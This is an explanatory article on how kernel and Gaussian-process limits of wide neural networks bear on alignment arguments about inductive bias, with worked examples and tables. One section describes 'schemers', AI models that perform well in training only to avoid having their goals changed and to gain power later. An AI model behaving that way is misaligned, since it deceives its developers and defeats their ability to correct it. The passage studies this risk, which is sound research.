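# Kernel and Gaussian-process approximations in alignment arguments about inductive bias

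## The question: which of many equally good models training selects

The inductive bias of a training process is whatever leads it to select one model over another when both fit the training data equally well. It matters to AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because models that behave equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere. Some arguments about which goals an AI system will learn, and how likely it is to deceive its developers, therefore rely on assumptions about inductive bias. One common assumption is that training a neural network resembles drawing a model at random from all those that fit the data, with simpler models more likely to be drawn. Much of the mathematics behind this assumption describes extremely wide networks, which behave as Gaussian processes or kernel machines, and researchers disagree about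 how well it applies to the networks that companies build.

### What the training data leave open

A neural network computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures error on a set of examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each step from a few examples at a time. The examples constrain the network's output only on those examples, so an enormous number of functions can fit them equally well. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies a small network that reads seven binary digits and answers yes or no. The 128 possible inputs can be labelled in 2^128 ways, almost all of which the network can express. If the labels of 32 inputs are fixed,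 2^96 labellings (about 8 × 10^28) still agree with all of them.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger illustrated the problem with an image classifier in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* In the training set, the shapes in the first class are all blue and share one outline, and those in the second are all red and share another. After training, the classifier is given the same outlines with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by outline both score perfectly in training, but they give opposite answers on the new images. Cotra had used a similar example in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, and pointed out that a network's sorting by colour reflects different assumptions from a person's, not a logical mistake.

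Hubinger says in his talk that the network always picks colour, but experiments support a slightly weaker claim. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on simple drawn figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on figures where these cues disagreed. Three different architectures, each trained from ten random starts, all relied mainly on colour. In two of the three, accuracy fell to chance whenever a cue other than colour defined the right answer. The ranking of cues also followed a rough measure of complexity, the number of parameters in the smallest network from one family that could memorise the labels. That number was about 1,200 for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape.

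Results for reinforcement learning agents are less uniform. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a small maze. The first agents were trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them went to the gem, as the colour rule predicts. Given a green line and the same gem, many went to the line and others to the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the maze layouts. Yellow in a digital image is red plus green, so an agent can find the yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of the split to which channel an agent used, though the correlation they found leaves a good deal unexplained (R² of 0.56). The colour rule therefore had more than one version, and the training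 task did not distinguish between them.

### Honest models and schemers

The alignment worry is the same problem with goals instead of colour and shape. Cotra compares a developer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it, judging the candidates only by trial work. Some candidates want to help, while others want the company for their own purposes and do the trial work just as well in order to get the job. Cotra calls the second group schemers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, narrows the term to AIs that understand how their training works and aim for high reward in it specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. For most purposes, a broader definition is enough, in which a schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means to a goal of its own beyond training. Older texts use the term "deceptively aligned model".

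Suppose an honest model and a schemer both understand what the developers want. On a training example, the honest model gives the wanted answer because it has the goal the developers intended. The schemer gives the same answer because a worse one might lead to further training that changes its goal. A loss computed from outputs is therefore the same for both, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them, since the schemer has the same reason to pass those. The two models behave differently only where the schemer could act on its own goal without being corrected, and by assumption the training data contain no such case. Hubinger concludes that inductive bias decides whether training produces the honest model or the schemer.

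Treating the models as exactly equally good is an idealisation. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to comply with training, which may reduce its performance. The training data would then favour the honest model, though nobody has measured by how much for a real schemer.

### Volume, prior and posterior

Training changes a network's weights, but developers care about its behaviour. The parameter-function map, a term from Valle Pérez and colleagues, takes each setting of the weights to the input-output function the network then computes. Many settings compute the same function. The volume of a function f is the probability that the network computes f when its weights are drawn from the distribution that training starts from. The volume of a class of functions, such as all those that sort by colour, is the sum of its members' volumes. The prior P(f) is the probability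 distribution that gives each function its volume.

A training set S turns the prior into a posterior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define the Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) by a procedure that involves no gradients at all: draw weights at random, throw away every draw that gets a training example wrong, and record how often f turns up among the rest. In symbols,

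P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total volume of all functions that fit. The surviving functions keep the proportions they had before any data came in. For a learner that worked in exactly this way, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, observe, the prior would be the whole of the inductive bias.

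P_SGD(f|S) describes real training, which does not discard draws. It is the probability that SGD on S ends at f, over random starts and random orders of the data. This probability depends on when training stops. Mingard and colleagues (2020) normally stop after the first pass through the data with no errors, and treat further training as a separate condition called overtraining.

### A network with two weights

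The smallest useful example has two weights and computes

f(x) = sign(w1 x1 + w2 x2),

where w1 and w2 start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, describes this kind of linear predictor as a network with a single neuron and no activation function. Consider three inputs. On (1,0) the output is the sign of w1, on (0,1) it is the sign of w2, and on (1,1) it is the sign of w1 + w2.

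Of the eight possible sign patterns, + + − and − − + cannot occur, because two numbers with the same sign have a sum with that sign. The pair (w1, w2) is a point in the plane, and its Gaussian distribution looks the same in every direction, so the volume of a wedge with its tip at the origin is its angle divided by 360 degrees. The pattern + + + occurs when both weights are positive, and − − − when both are negative. Each of these regions is a 90-degree wedge, so each pattern has volume 1/4. Where w1 is positive and w2 is negative, the line w1 + w2 = 0 cuts the quarter-plane into two 45-degree wedges, so + − + and + − − have volume 1/8 each. By symmetry, so do − + + and − + −.

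The six volumes agree with a theorem in the 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues. For a network of this form with n binary inputs and symmetrically distributed weights, the number of input vectors with a positive output is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. With n = 2, that means 0, 1, 2 or 3 positive outputs with probability 1/4 each. The number can't be 4 because (0,0) never gives a positive sum. The two functions that give the same answer on all three other inputs each have twice the volume of any other function, so even this network has a slight bias towards simple functions before training.

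Suppose the training set is the single observation that (1,0) is positive. Three functions fit it: + + +, + − + and + − −. Two of them make (1,1) positive, so weighting the three equally gives a probability of 2/3 that (1,1) is positive. The posterior weights them by volume. Those two have a combined volume of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, out of 1/2 for all three, so the posterior probability is 3/4.

Gradient descent gives a third number, 5/8, if the steps are tiny and training stops as soon as the point is fitted. The second coordinate of the data point is zero, so the loss does not depend on w2, and training moves only w1. Half of all runs start with w1 positive. They need no training, and 3/4 of them classify (1,1) as positive. The other half start with w1 negative, and training moves w1 to just above zero. The sign of w1 + w2 is then the sign of w2, so these runs classify (1,1) as positive half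 the time. Averaging 3/4 and 1/2 gives 5/8.

The answer changes again if training goes on. With the logistic loss, here log(1 + e^(−w1)), a larger w1 always means a smaller loss, so w1 grows without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general form of this result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Whenever a linear classifier can fit the data, gradient descent on such a loss makes the weights grow like the logarithm of training time, and from any starting point their direction approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. In the example that direction is (1,0). Since w2 stays where it started, w1 eventually outweighs it in every run, and the probability that (1,1) is positive tends to 1. But w1 grows slowly. Starting from 0, it reaches 3 after about 22 units of time (step size multiplied by number of steps) and 6 only after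 about 408. A w1 of 3 is enough to make (1,1) positive in all but about one run in 740.

The loss function also matters. Squared error with a target of 1 brings w1 to 1 and holds it there, which makes the probability 0.84. The table gives the probability of each surviving function, with the signs in the order (1,0), (0,1), (1,1).

| Rule | + + + | + − + | + − − | (1,1) positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
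| Count possible functions equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bayesian posterior | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Tiny gradient steps, stop at first fit | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| Squared error, trained to the end | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Logistic loss, in the limit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The posterior and gradient descent differ because they leave w1 with different distributions. The Bayesian procedure discards every draw with negative w1 and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas gradient descent keeps every draw and moves w1. If gradient descent stops at the first fit, it moves only the runs that started with negative w1, and it leaves them with w1 barely above zero, where w2 alone decides the sign on (1,1). Longer training also moves the runs that started with positive w1. Squared error brings w1 to 1 in every run, and logistic loss keeps raising it in every run. On the input (0,1), where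 training changes nothing, the posterior and all three kinds of training agree on 1/2, so agreement on one input doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Agreement can also depend on when training stops, because as logistic training continues past the first fit, the probability for (1,1) rises from 5/8 towards 1 and equals the posterior's 3/4 at only one moment.

### From the example to goals

Arguments about AI systems do not always distinguish between counting functions, measuring their volume and running gradient descent. Carlsmith, for instance, discusses arguments that appeal to the comparative number "and/or" the measure of schemer-like goals that perform well in training. Number and measure are the first two rows of the table. Experiments can also fail to separate the three. Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by the abundance of colour solutions among all settings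 of the weights, but one of their main tests disturbs a trained network, trains it again and checks whether it still relies on the same cue. This test measures where training leads, and only indirectly measures volume.

In large networks the distinction may matter less. The volumes in the example differ by a factor of two, whereas Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that in deep networks they vary exponentially from one function to another. If one function has a billion times the volume of its rival, a training method that distorts the ratio by a factor of three still ends at the first almost every time. Valle Pérez and colleagues go further and assume, informally, that SGD samples the weights that fit the data close to uniformly. The last row of the table shows why this can't be taken for granted. A function there has a quarter of the posterior, but its share falls to zero with continued training,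 which the ratio of volumes would not have predicted.

It is less clear what volume to assign to "all networks with this goal" than to all networks that give (1,1) a particular label. The label can be read directly off the function, but a goal can be seen, if at all, across many situations. We therefore need to know when the volume of a class of networks is a good guide to how often gradient descent ends in that class, and whether it is still a good guide when the classes differ in their goals.

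## How very wide networks become Gaussian processes and kernel machines

For an ordinary network, it is hard to compute either the volume of a function or the chance that gradient descent ends at it. But exact formulas exist in the limit where the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity. One describes the functions that random weights produce, which follow a neural-network Gaussian process (NNGP). The other uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to describe the functions that gradient descent reaches. Comparing the two formulas shows that the Bayesian posterior generally differs from the result of training.

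### Random weights and the central limit theorem

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. Unit j multiplies the input vector x by its weights w_j, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, and passes the result on with an output weight a_j:

f(x) = √(2/n) · [a_1 φ(w_1·x) + … + a_n φ(w_n·x)].

Each weight starts as an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. The function φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The factor √(2/n) keeps the typical output size the same at every width.

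For a single input, the output is a sum of n independent random terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The same theorem makes the outputs at several inputs jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. The mean is zero, so the covariance, or kernel, describes the process completely:

K(x, x') = E[f(x) f(x')] = 2 E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x')].

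Radford Neal derived this limit in the mid-1990s for networks with one hidden layer. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle γ, in radians, the average works out as

K = [sin γ + (π − γ) cos γ] / π.

This equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.755 for inputs 45 degrees apart and 0.318 at 90 degrees.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time. Once the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, each unit of the second receives an independent draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. The second layer then adds up independent terms in its turn, and the central limit theorem applies again. If the weights have variance σ_w² divided by the width and the biases (constants that each unit adds to its input) have variance σ_b², the kernel after layer l is

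K_l(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)],

where u and v are Gaussian with mean zero and covariances from K_{l−1}. The calculation needs only three numbers from the previous layer: the variance at each of the two inputs and the covariance between them. In the ReLU example, a second hidden layer raises the kernel from 0.755 to 0.792 at 45 degrees and from 0.318 to 0.494 at 90 degrees. Further layers continue this drift, and Lee and colleagues (2017) note that at great depth every pair of inputs to a ReLU network becomes perfectly correlated. The kernel then carries almost no information about which inputs are alike.

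Conditioning a Gaussian process on data takes only linear algebra. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their targets, K(X,X) for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x,X) for the row of values between a new input x and the training inputs. If the function must pass exactly through the targets, its value at x is Gaussian with

mean K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ Y and variance K(x,x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ K(X,x).

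If the targets contain Gaussian noise of variance σ², K(X,X) + σ²I replaces K(X,X). Suppose the only training example is the input (1,0) with a noise-free target of 1. At a unit-length input 45 degrees away, the posterior mean is 0.755 and the variance is 1 − 0.755² = 0.429. At 90 degrees, the mean is 0.318 and the variance is 0.899, so the example has little influence there.

To get this posterior, the Bayesian procedure keeps only draws whose output equals 1. This is a stricter condition than in the two-weight example, where it kept every draw with the right sign. Conditioning on class labels doesn't give such a simple formula, so Lee and colleagues (2017) treated classification as regression on numerical labels.

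The data do not change the kernel. Pleiss and Cunningham, in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021), recall that Neal found the limit "disappointing" for the related reason that infinite networks have no hidden units that represent hidden features. They also give a second proof of the limit that does not use the central limit theorem. Given the hidden layer, the output is exactly Gaussian at any width, with a covariance that depends on the random hidden weights. The network is a Gaussian process if and only if that covariance is the same for almost every draw of those weights. At infinite width, averaging over the units makes it the same.

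### Gradient descent with a constant kernel

Write θ for all the weights together and θ_0 for their starting values. Near the start, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x) · (θ − θ_0),

where f_0 is the starting function and ∇f_0(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. This approximation, the network's linearisation, is linear in the weights but usually not in the input.

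Consider gradient descent in tiny steps on the squared loss, half the sum of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the training examples. Each example pushes the weights along its own gradient ∇f(x_i), in proportion to its error. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), with Θ(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x').

Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. The equation holds for a network of any width, but in a finite network Θ changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the infinite-width limit Θ is non-random at initialization and stays constant throughout training.

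The example network shows why. Its kernel has one part from the output weights and another from the hidden weights:

Θ(x, x') = (2/n) Σ_j φ(w_j·x) φ(w_j·x') + (2/n) Σ_j a_j² φ'(w_j·x) φ'(w_j·x') (x·x').

Both parts are averages over n independent units, so by the law of large numbers they settle at fixed values. The first becomes K. For inputs of length 1 the second becomes (1 − γ/π) cos γ, and the sum is

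Θ = [sin γ + 2(π − γ) cos γ] / π,

which is 2 for identical inputs, 1.286 at 45 degrees and 0.318 at 90 degrees.

The gradient for each weight is of order 1/√n, so training moves each weight by about that much. Each unit then changes the output by order 1/√n times 1/√n, or 1/n, and n such changes add up to a change of order 1. The network can therefore fit its targets while each hidden unit's response changes by an amount that vanishes as the width grows. Since Θ is an average of those responses and their derivatives, it also barely changes. The proofs that kernel limits exclude feature learning start from the same fact that the hidden units barely change.

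*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under certain conditions, a network of width n differs from its linearisation by at most order 1/√n throughout training. In experiments by Jacot and colleagues, the kernel changed less during training in wider networks. After 200 steps, it had visibly grown at width 500 but was almost unchanged at width 10,000.

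With Θ constant, the equation for the output has an exact solution:

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−Θ(X,X) t)] (Y − f_0(X)).

The exponential vanishes as t grows, provided Θ(X,X) is invertible. If the network starts as the zero function, its prediction at a new input x then approaches Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ Y, a weighted sum of kernel values between x and the training inputs. A predictor of this form is called a kernel machine. If the starting function f_0 is random, the prediction also includes the part of f_0 that training did not remove.

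### Why smooth functions come first

The exponential determines the order in which the network fits different parts of the target. The initial error can be split into components along the eigenvectors of Θ(X,X). A component with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt), independently of the others, so training removes the components with large eigenvalues first.

Which functions have large eigenvalues depends on the kernel and the inputs. Suppose the training inputs are a large number of points spread evenly around the unit circle. The example kernels depend only on the angle between inputs, so their eigenfunctions are waves around the circle, cos kγ and sin kγ. The eigenvalue of a wave is the average over the circle of the kernel times cos kγ. A smooth kernel hardly changes over one short wavelength, so the positive and negative halves of a rapid wave nearly cancel. For even k the integral gives

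4 / [π²(k² − 1)²] for the NNGP kernel and (2k² + 6) / [π²(k² − 1)²] for the NTK.

The table gives these values, the two eigenvalues for k = 1, and the time training takes to halve each component of the error. The loss is half the average squared error over the inputs. Training only the output weights leaves only the first part of Θ, so the NNGP kernel governs that case.

| Waves around the circle | NNGP eigenvalue | NTK eigenvalue | Halving time, output weights only | Halving time, all weights |
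|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.405 | 0.608 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.0450 | 0.158 | 15 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.00180 | 0.0171 | 385 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.000102 | 0.00342 | 6,790 | 203 |

This preference for slowly varying functions is known as spectral bias. Odd frequencies above 1 are a special case, with eigenvalue zero, because without biases the example network can only represent functions whose odd part, [f(x) − f(−x)]/2, is linear. Jacot and colleagues prove that if a network has biases and at least one hidden layer, its NTK has no zero eigenvalues for inputs on a sphere, provided φ is not a polynomial.

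The eigenvalues can also be very unequal for real data, which lack the symmetry of a circle. For 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first corresponds almost exactly to the constant function, so a very wide network fits that component about 40 times as fast as the next.

Spectral bias also matters after the network has fitted the data perfectly. If training starts from the zero function, it ends at the function with the smallest value of Σ c_k²/λ_k among those that fit the data, where c_k is the size of the function's component with eigenvalue λ_k. Fast waves add more to this sum because their eigenvalues are small. A wave of frequency 8 adds 441 times as much as a wave of frequency 2 of the same size under the NNGP kernel, but only 46 times as much under the NTK. In this example, training all the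 weights therefore produces a weaker bias toward smooth functions than training the output weights alone.

Smoothness also differs from having a short description. The function cos 1000γ takes only a few symbols to write, but under the NTK its error takes about 3.4 million units of time to halve. Spectral bias on its own is therefore weak evidence of a bias toward functions with short descriptions.

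### Training all layers does not sample the posterior

If gradient descent trains only the last layer, an infinitely wide network does sample the NNGP posterior. With K in place of Θ, the function at the end of training is

f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ Y + [f_0(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ f_0(X)].

The first term is the posterior mean. The bracketed term is the part of the starting function at x that its values at the training inputs do not predict, and its variance is exactly the posterior variance. Training from a random start therefore gives one draw from the posterior, a procedure that Lee and colleagues (2019), following earlier work, call "sample-then-optimize". The two-weight network behaved this way under squared error, so its 0.84 probability of a positive output on (1,1) is the Gaussian-process posterior probability given an output of exactly 1 on (1,0).

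When all layers are trained, both terms use Θ, but the starting function f_0 is still drawn from the process with kernel K, so the correction no longer matches the randomness in f_0. Lee and colleagues (2019) conclude that the distribution, although Gaussian, is in general not the posterior of any probabilistic model. The exception is when K and Θ are multiples of each other, as in a network without biases whose φ is the identity function.

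He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the mismatch to missing variance. The last layer contributes K to the tangent kernel and the earlier layers contribute Θ − K, but the starting function has only the variance K. Their remedy is to add a fixed random function δ to the network and leave it untrained:

δ(x) = ∇f_0(x) · θ*,

where θ* is a fresh random draw of the weights with the last layer set to zero. In the infinite-width limit δ has kernel Θ − K and is independent of f_0, so their sum has kernel Θ. Training all layers under squared loss then gives a draw from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ.

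The next table applies each procedure to the example with one training point, the input (1,0) with target 1.

| Procedure | Mean at 45° | Variance at 45° | Positive at 45° | Positive at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior, or training the last layer only | 0.755 | 0.429 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Training all layers | 0.643 | 0.442 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Training all layers with δ added | 0.643 | 1.173 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

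The procedure with δ moves further from the NNGP posterior than ordinary training does. It restores a posterior, but its prior no longer reflects the volumes of functions in the random network. He et al. prove that the ordering of the variances in the table holds in general.

Lee and colleagues (2019) compared the distributions in networks of finite width. They trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples and measured their outputs along a line between two training inputs of different classes. The mean and spread of the outputs matched the NTK formula at each stage of training, while the NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different. In the kernel regime, training therefore only approximates Bayesian sampling, and the size of the error depends on the architecture, the data and the input.

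### Lazy training depends on scale

Width is only one way to reach the kernel regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training "lazy" when the model stays close to its linearisation, and shows that a large output scale can cause this in almost any smooth model.

Even a model with a single weight can train lazily, with an almost constant tangent kernel, if its output is scaled up enough. Let f(w) = α(w² − 1), with starting weight w = 1 and target output 1. The output starts at zero, and training must bring w to √(1 + 1/α). If α = 1, the weight rises to 1.414 and the tangent kernel, (2αw)², doubles. If α = 100, the weight rises only to 1.005 and the kernel grows by 1 per cent.

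For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a general test. Training is lazy if

‖f_0 − y‖ · ‖D²f_0‖ / ‖Df_0‖² is much smaller than 1,

where Df_0 and D²f_0 are the first and second derivatives of the model with respect to its weights at the start. The first factor is how far the output has to move. The rest measures how quickly the gradient changes compared with the gradient itself. Multiplying a model's output by α divides the ratio by α, as long as the initial error stays bounded. In the one-weight model the ratio is 1/(2α).

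Larger starting weights can have the same effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every starting weight by c multiplies the output scale by c^q. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on data generated by a smaller network with three hidden units. The trained network's hidden units turned towards the directions of those three units when the starting weights were small, but barely moved when they were large. Training error was close to zero in both cases, but the lazy network did worse on new data.

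By the same result, training a two-layer network with m units and an output factor α(m) becomes lazy as m grows if m · α(m) tends to infinity. The factor of order 1/√m in the derivation above satisfies this condition. With a factor of 1/m, m · α(m) stays at 1, and suitable step sizes lead to a different infinite-width limit, the mean-field limit, in which individual units keep moving. Whether a very wide network is in the kernel regime therefore depends on how its output is scaled.

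### Conditions of each result

| Result | Network and data | Start | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network is a Gaussian process (Lee and colleagues (2017)) | Fixed depth, finitely many inputs, widths to infinity | Independent weights, mean zero, variance proportional to 1/width | None |
| Exact posterior formula (Lee and colleagues (2017)) | As above | As above | None; numerical targets, exact or with Gaussian noise |
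| Training samples that posterior (Lee and colleagues (2019)) | As above, with K(X,X) invertible | As above | Last layer only, squared loss, tiny steps, to convergence |
| NTK stays constant (Jacot and colleagues) | Fixed depth and data, widths to infinity one after another, φ twice differentiable | Standard Gaussian weights with factors of 1/√width | Tiny steps; accumulated error signal stays bounded |
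| Network follows its linearisation at all times (Lee and colleagues (2019)) | Fixed depth and data, widths in fixed ratios, distinct inputs, φ' without jumps, positive NTK eigenvalues | Gaussian weights, variance proportional to 1/width | All layers, squared loss, full dataset at each step, learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max) |
| Posterior with prior kernel Θ (He and colleagues) | Infinite width, as for the NTK | Random function δ added | All layers, squared loss |
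| Lazy training at any width (Chizat and colleagues) | Smooth model | Output zero | Large output scale, tiny steps; a fixed time span unless the loss is strongly convex |

Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the NTK on the training inputs. The limit on the learning rate applies when the network's formula contains the factors of 1/√width. In the usual parameterisation, which has no such factors, the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to 1/width.

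Common practice violates several of these conditions. ReLU's derivative is discontinuous, so neither NTK theorem in the table covers it, although Jacot and colleagues think the smoothness conditions are not strictly necessary. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) presents the kernel approximation for a two-layer ReLU network. In experiments by Lee and colleagues (2019) with up to 4,096 examples, the gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the number of examples and shrank with width.

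The choice of loss has a larger effect. Under squared loss the outputs settle at their targets, but under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, some outputs keep growing, as the weight w1 did under logistic loss in the two-weight example. Lee and colleagues (2019) found that with cross-entropy the linearisation can become much less accurate late in training, especially in narrower networks. Even where the NTK theorem applies, *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states only that the kernel stays constant up to a bound on training time.

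All the infinite-width results hold the depth fixed while width grows, and the ReLU example shows what goes wrong otherwise. In a network with n units per layer and no biases, each hidden layer multiplies K(x,x) by the average of n independent random numbers with mean 1 and variance 5. After L layers the variance of K(x,x), relative to its squared mean, is

(1 + 5/n)^L − 1.

For layers of 1,000 units, this is 0.05 at a depth of 10 and 0.65 at a depth of 100. If depth and width stay equal as they grow, it tends to e⁵ − 1, about 147, instead of zero. The kernel then stays random, so by Pleiss and Cunningham's criterion the network does not become a Gaussian process. Their own analysis also finds that width makes the distribution of outputs more Gaussian and depth makes it less so.

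Other architectures can have kernel limits too. According to He and colleagues, Greg Yang proved that the NTK converges for a variety of them when all widths grow together. Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text, need an additional condition. An attention head weights each position using a score, the inner product of two vectors of length d, usually divided by √d. With independent random weights, this scaled sum of d random terms approaches a Gaussian random variable as d grows, not a constant. All the head's outputs share these random scores, so their covariance stays random however large d becomes, and a single head has no Gaussian-process limit under the usual scaling. The limit returns if the number of independent heads also grows without bound, because summing over the heads then averages out the randomness, or if the scores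 are divided by d, which makes them tend to zero.

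## The case that training approximately samples a Bayesian posterior

Training every layer of a very wide network with gradient descent produces approximately, but not exactly, a sample from the Bayesian posterior. A group based mainly at Oxford, including Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis, argues that the difference is small for ordinary data. In their view, the volumes of parameter space that produce different functions vary by so many orders of magnitude that almost any reasonable training method ends at the functions with the largest volumes. The inductive bias would then come mainly from the parameter-function map, with SGD adding only corrections. The group developed this view between 2018 and 2021 and has since tested it by changing the volumes.

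### Sampling a seven-input network

Valle Pérez and colleagues began with the small network that reads seven binary digits. It has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew its weights at random up to 10^10 times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. Instead some functions appeared again and again, and the probability of the function in rank r closely followed Zipf's law,

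P(r) = 1 / (r ln N), where N = 2^128 is the number of possible functions.

The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10^10 draws can confirm the formula over only about eight of those orders of magnitude, because rarer functions hardly ever appear in it. The rest of the range is extrapolated. Replacing the Gaussian distribution of weights with a uniform one, or changing its variance, made little difference to the curve.

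To find out whether the common functions were also simple, the group needed a measure of complexity. A function's 128 outputs, listed in numerical order of the inputs, form a string x of binary digits. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a compression method from 1976, reads such a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. Regular strings need few words. If N_w(x) is the number of words and n the length of the string, the complexity is

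K(f) = log2(n) · [N_w(x) + N_w(x reversed)] / 2,

except that the two constant strings get the value log2(n), which is 7 here. For example, the function that copies the last input digit gives the string 0101…01. The algorithm cuts it into 0, then 1, then a single word for everything else, since the rest repeats the beginning. That makes three words in either direction and a complexity of 21. The function that copies the first digit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and its complexity is also 21. An irregular string needs many more words. One of the functions that the group later used as a training target had a complexity of 84.

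All the high-probability functions in the sample had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also fell as other measures increased, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input.

This bias arises partly because the weight on one input digit affects all 64 inputs in which that digit is 1, so random weights tend to push many outputs in the same direction. Almost any method that gives similar answers to similar inputs would look strongly biased towards simplicity compared with 2^128 arbitrary labellings. The sampling result therefore helps to explain how a network can generalise at all, but it doesn't distinguish neural networks from other methods. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect their approach to apply to other methods with simple parameter-function maps.

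### The simplicity bound

The theoretical explanation for the pattern is an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for a broad class of maps with randomly chosen inputs. For a neural network, the map's input is a setting of the weights and its output is the function f that the network computes. The bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

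where a and b depend on the map but not on f, and a is positive. K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that prints it. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Lempel-Ziv complexity takes its place.

The bound descends from a coding theorem that Leonid Levin published in 1974. A simple version of the argument applies to any map with finitely many inputs and outputs. Anyone who can compute the map can work out the probability P(f) of each output, then give each output a binary codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) digits, so that common outputs get short codewords. A program that contains a description of the map followed by the codeword for f can print f. The shortest program for f is therefore no longer than log2(1/P(f)) + c, where c covers the description of the map. Rearranging gives

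P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

A function that random weights produce often must therefore have a short description. The argument is informative only if c is small compared with the complexity of typical outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the description of a network grows logarithmically with the number of inputs, so this condition holds for large enough networks. The condition probably fails at seven inputs, because a program that evaluates a neural network is likely to be longer than the 128 digits needed to write out any function in full. The evidence at that size is the measured fit, with a and b adjusted to the map.

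An upper bound does not establish that there is any bias, since a map that makes every function equally likely also satisfies it, as Mingard and colleagues (2020) note. It also does not determine how much volume a particular simple function has. Skalse gives the example of copying a binary number from input to output. The rule is very short, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. Skalse attributes this to the rule's small volume, since such a network has no simple way to represent it.

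Functions far below the bound can't hold much probability in total. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) explains that outputs further below the bound come from simpler inputs, which are rare. This limits only the functions' combined share, so an individual function with a short description can still have a small volume.

Researchers have since reported the same pattern in many other systems. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists deep neural networks alongside protein structures, models of financial time series and dynamical systems. There is still no general rule for which maps will show the pattern, according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024).

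### The first comparisons with training

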